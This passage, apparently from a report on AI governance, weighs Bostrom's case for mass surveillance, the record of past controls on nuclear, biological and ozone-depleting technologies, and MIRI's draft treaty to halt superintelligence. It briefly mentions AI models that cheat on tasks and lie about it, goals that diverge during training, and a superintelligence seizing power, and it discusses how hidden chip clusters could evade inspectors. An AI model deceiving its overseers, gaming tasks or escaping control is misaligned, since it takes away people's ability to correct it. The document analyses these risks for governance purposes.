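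Only about one in 10,000 people flagged would be a real attacker. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but this system would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each one.

Human reviewers could clear most of them, but if they cleared 99.9 per cent of the innocent, 8,000 would remain under suspicion. If they also cleared 1 per cent of the real attackers by mistake, the number getting through would double from 8 to 16. The work might be manageable if the 8 million alarms came over a year, since about 4,000 full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each. If that many came every day, the system would need a million reviewers on duty. Some of them would be corrupt or malicious, and people who wanted to attack a city would have a strong reason to apply for the job.

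### Powers that outlast the danger

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, but a government that can stop any illegal act can also stop any act it chooses to make illegal. A despot could stop a rebel before anyone else joined. If the despot ran a world government, dissidents would have no foreign country to flee to, and there would be no other political system to show that people could live differently.

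Bostrom admits this danger and offers several replies. One is "structured transparency", which would require several independent bodies to give permission before the system operated, and would show each official only the information needed for a decision. This could help if the bodies really are independent, because a despot would then have to capture each of them. If one president appoints them all, a despot only has to win the presidency.

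He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024), contains evidence for and against this. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left little time to design safeguards. Yet its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance two decades later, and a standby system, once used, could persist in the same way. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers suffered more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That does not prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, because badly run states may be prone to both.

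Bostrom says some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction. However, his definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilisation could recover within a few generations. Accepting a small risk of permanent tyranny to avoid an equally small risk of a recoverable disaster would be a bad trade. Accepting that risk would make more sense if the alternative were extinction, or if devastation were much more likely than tyranny.

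### Is the danger real, and can anyone find it first?

Robin Hanson, the economist who favours integrating AGIs into society, responded to an early version of the argument in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thought that Bostrom had looked harder for overlooked benefits of stronger government than for overlooked harms. He also doubted the popular belief that technology is making small groups more destructive, because he had never seen a data series that showed it. His post quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the unilateralist's curse, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. Sandberg reckoned that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavy weapons need large support teams. One reader objected that a weapon's price doesn't limit thieves, since they don't pay it.

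Past data can neither refute nor support the hypothesis, since a black ball would by definition break with the past. Because no past data could refute it, a government could use the mere possibility of a black ball to justify surveillance indefinitely. Hanson also warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes, just as lawyers warn against basing law on "bad cases". For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, there may be another, such as a permanent world dictatorship, that would justify less.

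In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that the danger deserves serious attention, but he wants people to examine possible technologies before inventing them. Because technologies depend on one another, he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. The map could leave out details, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Policymakers could use such a map to steer away from dangerous branches instead of policing people after the invention.

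The car analogy is weak in that mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars, while nobody has seen a black ball. A map would also help attackers find what they were looking for, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information. The mapmakers would have to keep their work on the most dangerous branches secret, which would make it hard for others to check.

Ćirković also proposes studying the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation. He suspects that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of them. A fictional example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after watching Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism would create more attackers, and governments would respond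 with more surveillance.

He illustrates the effect with a novel, not a measurement. The effect would have to be very large to defeat a system that worked well. If police stop 99 per cent of attackers, surveillance increases the number of successful attacks only if it multiplies the number of attackers more than a hundredfold. If police stop only half, more than doubling the number is enough. The vicious circle is therefore most worrying where surveillance is oppressive but not very effective. Bostrom's calculation suggests that reducing the number of attackers would not achieve much alone, but doing so could buy time and requires no surveillance.

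### Who decides what counts as a danger

When Cremer and Kemp (2021) released the first version of their critique, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They object to letting a small group of experts define a risk that everyone shares. In earlier work, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and want scholars to study catastrophes separately from their own views about which futures are worth having.

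This objection is weaker against the vulnerable world hypothesis than against that earlier definition, because almost anybody would call 1.2 billion deaths a disaster. It is stronger against the remedy. Cremer and Kemp describe Bostrom as arguing for the need for extreme surveillance, which overstates his position, but they are right that some people will find such surveillance attractive and others will be horrified by it. People can be experts on pathogens without knowing how much privacy to give up for protection from them. Bostrom suggests in a note that a hundred randomly chosen citizens could vote on each suspicious video, and that the police would see it if ten of them were concerned. This would let the public judge suspects, but it would not give them a say over the surveillance system itself.

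Secrecy makes it harder for people to give informed consent, but officials who explain what they are looking for may teach attackers what to try. The American journalist Howard Morland, who published hydrogen bomb secrets in a magazine in 1979, argued that letting a few experts close a subject to discussion helped the nuclear establishment carry on unchallenged. Democracy is not a complete safeguard, because a majority frightened by an attack could vote for the Panopticon, which could later be used to silence a minority.

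James O'Sullivan extends the complaint to AI in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, and that the warnings make them look like indispensable guardians who should not have to wait for democratic approval. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect present harms, including facial recognition that identifies protesters and software that tracks warehouse workers' movements.

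A speaker's motive does not show whether the warning is true. Developers gain if investors think their systems are powerful, but also if regulators think they are safe. A more useful test is whether the proposed remedy would restrain the speaker. O'Sullivan's own proposals pass this test. He proposes that developers demonstrate safety before deployment, that citizens' assemblies have real authority over contentious uses of AI, and that international limits apply to the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence could support all of these.

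### Watching developers instead of everyone

Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, because competition rewards developers for cutting safety. The dangerous actors in such a race are a few companies and states, so most of the argument for monitoring everyone does not apply. If inspectors monitored 1,000 large data centres with the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate as before, they would raise one false alarm instead of 8 million, and could investigate it thoroughly.

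The case for international authority applies better to AI. Domestic surveillance cannot restrain the government that runs it, and Bostrom thinks that stronger control at home could worsen conflict between states. Someone has to hold governments to a common limit, either through an enforceable treaty or, more dangerously, through a single AI project powerful enough to become a world government in practice. Inspection would not prevent misjudgement either, since inspectors might establish exactly what a developer was training and still share its mistaken belief that the system was safe.

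AI would also make the Panopticon more dangerous, because a ruler who replaced the million officers with obedient systems would no longer depend on people who could refuse orders. Bostrom mentions in a note that a centralised AI police force might let rulers kill large numbers of their own people without fear of revolt. A misaligned AI in the same position would already control the drones and have cameras in nearly every home.

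Monitoring only the large developers works as long as only they can build dangerous systems. If training became cheap, or if thieves stole the most capable models, dangerous AI would resemble easy nukes, and governments would have a reason to monitor ordinary people's computers. Imposing strict security on a few companies early could spare everyone else much more intrusive surveillance later.

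## How earlier controls on dangerous technology held up

People on both sides of the argument about trust cite the results of earlier attempts by governments and scientists to control dangerous technologies. Those who doubt that anyone could restrain AI developers point to the nuclear arms race, secret weapons programmes and false alarms that might have started a war. More hopeful people point to the recovering ozone layer and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that people can learn from this history what not to try, even where the two technologies differ.

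### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the official American offer to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of that March, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. The report started from the premise that inspections alone could not control atomic energy, so it proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out all the dangerous work. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

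Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to negotiate, made the plan tougher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave anything up. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium deposits and about the state of its research, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to go on negotiating. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the Americans would first destroy their bombs, within three months, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.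 The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Both experts and politicians misjudged a good deal in the early attempts to control nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's group believed technicians could "denature" uranium so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is impossible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American planners. Baruch made the veto his main issue, although the other countries could have gone to war over a serious violation whatever the voting rules were.

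Better negotiators would probably have failed too. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a likely enemy, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in Hatz's review, conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

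### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

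The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of Biopreparat's institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the ban took effect.

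An accident had nearly exposed the programme ten years earlier. Staff at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent in 1979, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused them of breaking the convention but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 the biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city, which found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

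Inspectors might have struggled too, because work on an anthrax vaccine can closely resemble work on an anthrax weapon, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* points out. The right to inspect also achieves little if governments are reluctant to use it. The later Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has carried one out.

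### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. In practice they checked the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. One method used huge electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s that Western analysts had considered obsolete. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

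The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must supply much more information, admit inspectors to undeclared places at short notice and let them take samples that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. But acceptance is voluntary, and a government can still try to leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

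Accurate inspections don't guarantee good decisions. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search eventually showed that the inspectors had been right.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear inspection system among the strongest precedents for controlling AI, but the pre-1991 version would be a poor one to copy. At Tuwaitha, in Iraq, nuclear inspectors checked only what the government had declared. AI inspectors would repeat that mistake if they visited only the data centres on a government's list.

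### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The group could not enforce the request, but no violation came to light. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that required stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, such as more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them.

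The moratorium was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months and affected few laboratories, most of which relied on public grants and the good opinion of other scientists. The rules that followed were harder to keep. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a rival team to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the American authorities had not yet certified.

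The danger was much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and regulators soon relaxed the rules. The scientists' misjudgement caused some delay, but people can undo that kind of error. Because the pause was so short and required so little sacrifice, we can infer little from its success about whether competitors would keep to a long one. The pause also did not restrain governments that wanted weapons. The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in the same period, partly to develop biological weapons with the new genetic methods.

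*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study that found similarities between the worries at Asilomar and those about AI, since both concerned new risks that were hard to reason about. Unlike most treaties, Berg's letter included a plan for ending the restraint, which was to hold a conference to decide what should happen next. Finke examined a set of nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

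### The ozone treaty and its first serious violation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974, scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and it took effect in 1989 (*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2025).

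*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative chemicals, and financial help for developing countries. The consensus was less complete at the time than it looks now. Researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but the strongest evidence that CFCs caused it came after the signing. Governments acted on a serious but unproven danger, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to do the same about AI. They had help from industry, since a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements.

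Members reported that they had ended CFC production by 2010. The concentration of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists announced in 2018 that somebody was probably making it again. NOAA (2021), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, gives these estimates of annual emissions, in tonnes:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
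|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| The years of high emissions (from 2014) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Scientists could detect and trace the CFC-11 emissions without permission to enter any factory. Thirteen remote stations measured the global rise, and other stations in East Asia caught polluted air that researchers traced back along the wind to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's environment ministry disputed the finding but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Inside Climate News reported a government crackdown on producers. Emissions then fell. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

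Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the later fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points, and NOAA could not say where the rest had come from because some regions had too few monitoring stations. The illicit production also left a large amount of CFC-11 in foam, which will leak for years. Still, the Chinese government had little reason to protect the offenders, because foam makers saved some money by using CFC-11 but the state gained no military advantage from it.

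### False alarms

Even when nobody cheats, people can lose control of a dangerous system by accident. At 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. This account, by the former official Robert Gates, appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). By the third call, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

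Software that simulated an attack somehow passed from a test into the live display at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and caused a false alarm. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same account, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault, which made it harder to correct than a technician's carelessness would have been.

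Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980. In two of them, a NORAD computer replaced some of the zeros in a routine message with 2s, so that "000" missiles became 2 and then 200. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect more false alerts from other causes, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible response.

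On 26 September 1983, the human safeguard on the Soviet side was the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. A new satellite system indicated that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he distrusted the system and judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

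### Are serious accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main evidence was case histories, above all the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested it had closed, and operators who thought the reactor had too much water reduced the emergency cooling it needed.

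Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied this theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons were a hard test for the theory because the military had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched the archives and found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

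Sagan also showed how a safeguard can add to the danger. The air force kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the radar had survived if contact with it was lost. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with both at once and taken this for an attack.

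A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that rarely fail despite doing dangerous work. They spent long periods on American aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres, and also studied an electricity company. They found constant training, several people checking the same task, and authority that passed in an emergency to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt landings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses this research to argue that good organisation can sometimes make up for unreliable technology. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same tradition and proposes public audits and adversarial tests for AI research.

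The evidence on both sides is weaker than it first appears. Perrow started with disasters, and the Berkeley group started with organisations that had good safety records, so neither had a fair sample of dangerous organisations. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any system with a clean record has not had its accident yet.

How often an organisation gets to practise helps reconcile the two accounts. Carrier crews land aircraft many times a day and soon find out when a procedure is bad. A missile warning crew has never seen a real nuclear attack, so it cannot learn from experience whether it would recognise one. Frontier AI developers get practice like the carrier crew's with ordinary faults, which users report within hours, but they are closer to the warning crew when judging whether a system would seize power, because they may see that failure only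 once.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are pessimistic about these developers, comparing them with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that an organisation can complete every required safety process and still cause a catastrophe. We cannot infer from three disasters how often organisations with the same habits avoid one, but these cases do suggest that an auditor should look for what a developer has got used to tolerating, as well as for missing paperwork.

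### Near misses that nobody survives to count

Past false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because if one had started a war that killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study the record.

If ten serious alarms each had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be about 35 per cent. Survivors in either case would look back on the same history of ten alarms and no war. By ordinary reasoning, their survival favours the 1 per cent figure by a factor of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, which is fairly weak evidence.

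The historical evidence may be weaker still. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that disasters which destroy their observers cast an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record, so people who rely on that record underestimate the risk. One objection is that survival can still be evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed the alternative. Philosophers still disagree about this. The problem is less severe for nuclear war, which would probably have left some survivors to write about it, than for a superintelligence that killed everyone.

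Ordinary secrecy also distorts the record. The public did not know about the alert of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Nobody can count undiscovered treaty violations, so some agreements may look more successful than they were.

Historians can partly avoid this problem by studying how each episode unfolded. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend this for the Baruch Plan, which they treat as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed. In 1979 several independent sensors contradicted the false display. The 1983 incident was probably more dangerous because much more depended on one officer's judgement, although neither incident led to a launch.

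### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

The agreements that held best had several advantages in common.

| Control | Could outsiders detect a violation? | Substitutes | Producers | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Only through inspections that Moscow feared | None | One state, with others following | Very high |
| Biological Weapons Convention (secretly broken) | Rarely | Other weapons | Many possible | High in Soviet eyes |
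| Nuclear inspections in Iraq (evaded, then strengthened) | Rarely before 1991, more often since | None for a state that wants a bomb | Few | Very high |
| DNA moratorium (held) | Through colleagues and publications | Safer experiments | Few laboratories | Little at first |
| Montreal Protocol (broken, then repaired) | Yes, from the air | Yes | Few companies | Almost none |

The moratorium and the Montreal Protocol had every advantage in the table, so we cannot tell from them which advantages were essential. Other nuclear agreements help answer that question. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 under inspection. Countries can evidently agree to give up weapons with military value when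 inspectors can count them and each side keeps others to defend itself. The 1987 agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

Violations would be harder to detect with AI than with CFCs, because a hidden training run leaves no chemical trace in the air. But it does need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled staff, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that these would make a superintelligence project difficult to hide from a rival state. Inspectors could check hardware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make this much harder. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with uranium.

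Inspectors must also be able to tell forbidden work from permitted work. This was easy with missiles but difficult with anthrax. AI is more like anthrax in this respect, because the same data centre can train a medical model or a military one. If the limit were on the size of training runs, inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a model is for, but some harmless systems would also be restricted.

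Some of what people want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. A hospital could use a narrow system to help read scans, but a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals has no such substitute. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that nobody can yet see a similar plateau for AI. Rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on how much AI capability is enough.

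AI is easier to control in that it has fewer producers, at least while training frontier models remains expensive. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that AI involves more varied actors than climate agreements do, and moves faster.

AI may differ most from earlier technologies in its speed. About five years passed between the first signs of excess CFC-11 and the public announcement, a tolerable delay because the ozone layer recovers over decades. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months, so a violation that went unnoticed for a year could reverse their positions. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, five years of undetected cheating would yield as much progress as fifty years of research at the old pace.

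Negotiators can still borrow from these agreements if they keep the differences in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty and lists a precedent for each of the treaty's articles. It cautions that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, and that a separate argument is needed to show the measure is effective.

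## A treaty to halt superintelligence

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt frontier AI development, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The team wants the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

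### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most uncompromising argument for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Developers create a modern AI through an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to find out what goals the system has, or to give it a chosen goal.

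Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet food helped them find energy, but people now make sweeteners that contain almost none. An AI trained to help people might likewise end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness during training. If it greatly outperformed people and did not need them, they would be unable to correct the mistake.

The MIRI drafters add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on their tasks and lie about it. These faults show that developers have imperfect control, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Many experts put the chance of extinction nearer 10 per cent. Some developers also hope that early AGIs will do the alignment research. The drafters reply that an AGI weak enough to be safe may not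 be able to solve the problem, and that people would have to trust one strong enough to solve it before it had done so. There may be a useful level of ability in between, but nobody knows how to identify it in advance.

People can support a halt without accepting the book's conclusion. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not specify who would judge the consensus or how to enforce the ban. The MIRI draft covers enforcement in much more detail than it covers who would judge the consensus.

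### Two governments in charge

Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that capability safely, so the treaty treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to argue about intentions, but a university team that breaks a limit by accident is in the same legal position as a secret state project.

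Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts only when both agree. The Council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, check training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Under Article XIV, all members attend a review conference every three years and can recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them.

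Two governments could set rules faster than 190 could, but the rest of the world would have no vote. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, instead proposes a fifteen-member council that includes the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The council would decide most matters by majority vote, and no country could block a decision alone. The United States and China might therefore refuse to join, because other countries could order inspections of their military sites.

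The two-member Council protects the halt from a single reckless government, since both members must agree to loosen the limits. But a member could tighten them alone only through the thirty-day emergency power. If AI methods kept improving, an unchanged limit would permit more capable systems each year, so a deadlock would gradually weaken the treaty.

### Limits on training

Articles II and IV set the following limits.

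| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation some completed training runs used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low limit because people could raise it later if it proved too strict, but might not survive one that was too high.

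The separate limit on further training deals with models that people already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments cannot recall every copy, but they could stop people from using large data centres to make them much more capable.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors check that the run uses only approved techniques, and the Technical Body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Article XIII also lets the Technical Body test finished models to check whether the limits are still low enough. The Technical Body can exempt safe work, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

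### Finding the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the treaty tracks hardware. Article V covers any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to register them within 120 days, house them in monitored buildings and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

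The drafters calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the 10²⁴ limit and estimated how soon the authorities could register the clusters after the treaty took effect.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
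| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. The delay matters less than it seems, because the smallest clusters are also the slowest.

Suppose a company registers 80,000 H100s, but sales records show that it bought 100,000. Each chip uses about 700 watts, so the missing 20,000 would need 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images might show heavy power lines and unusual heat at a supposed aluminium smelter, and inspectors could look inside. A hidden set of sixteen chips would use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. Satellites would not help find it, so the police would depend on sales records, informants and undercover officers posing as buyers.

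Sales records have gaps, and the drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit in little more than a day, but would need nearly four months for a run a hundred times larger. The low limit therefore gives inspectors some time between the first violation and a much more powerful model.

New chips would be easier to follow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which will make tracking chips harder if the treaty comes late.

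Article VII covers what owners do with registered chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one, so inspectors could hinder training by limiting the speed of the connections between machines. They could also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The drafters expect developing chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance to take two to five years.

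### Why the treaty restricts research too

A limit on FLOP controls how much computation developers use, but not what they can achieve with it. The drafters cite historical estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, methods would become 3⁵, or 243, times more efficient. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of 2.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, only about thirty models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

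Small clusters would become a worse problem. Sixteen H100s, which their owner would not have to register, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. After five years of the same progress, the same week's work would equal 2.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the original standard, more than twice the prohibited size.

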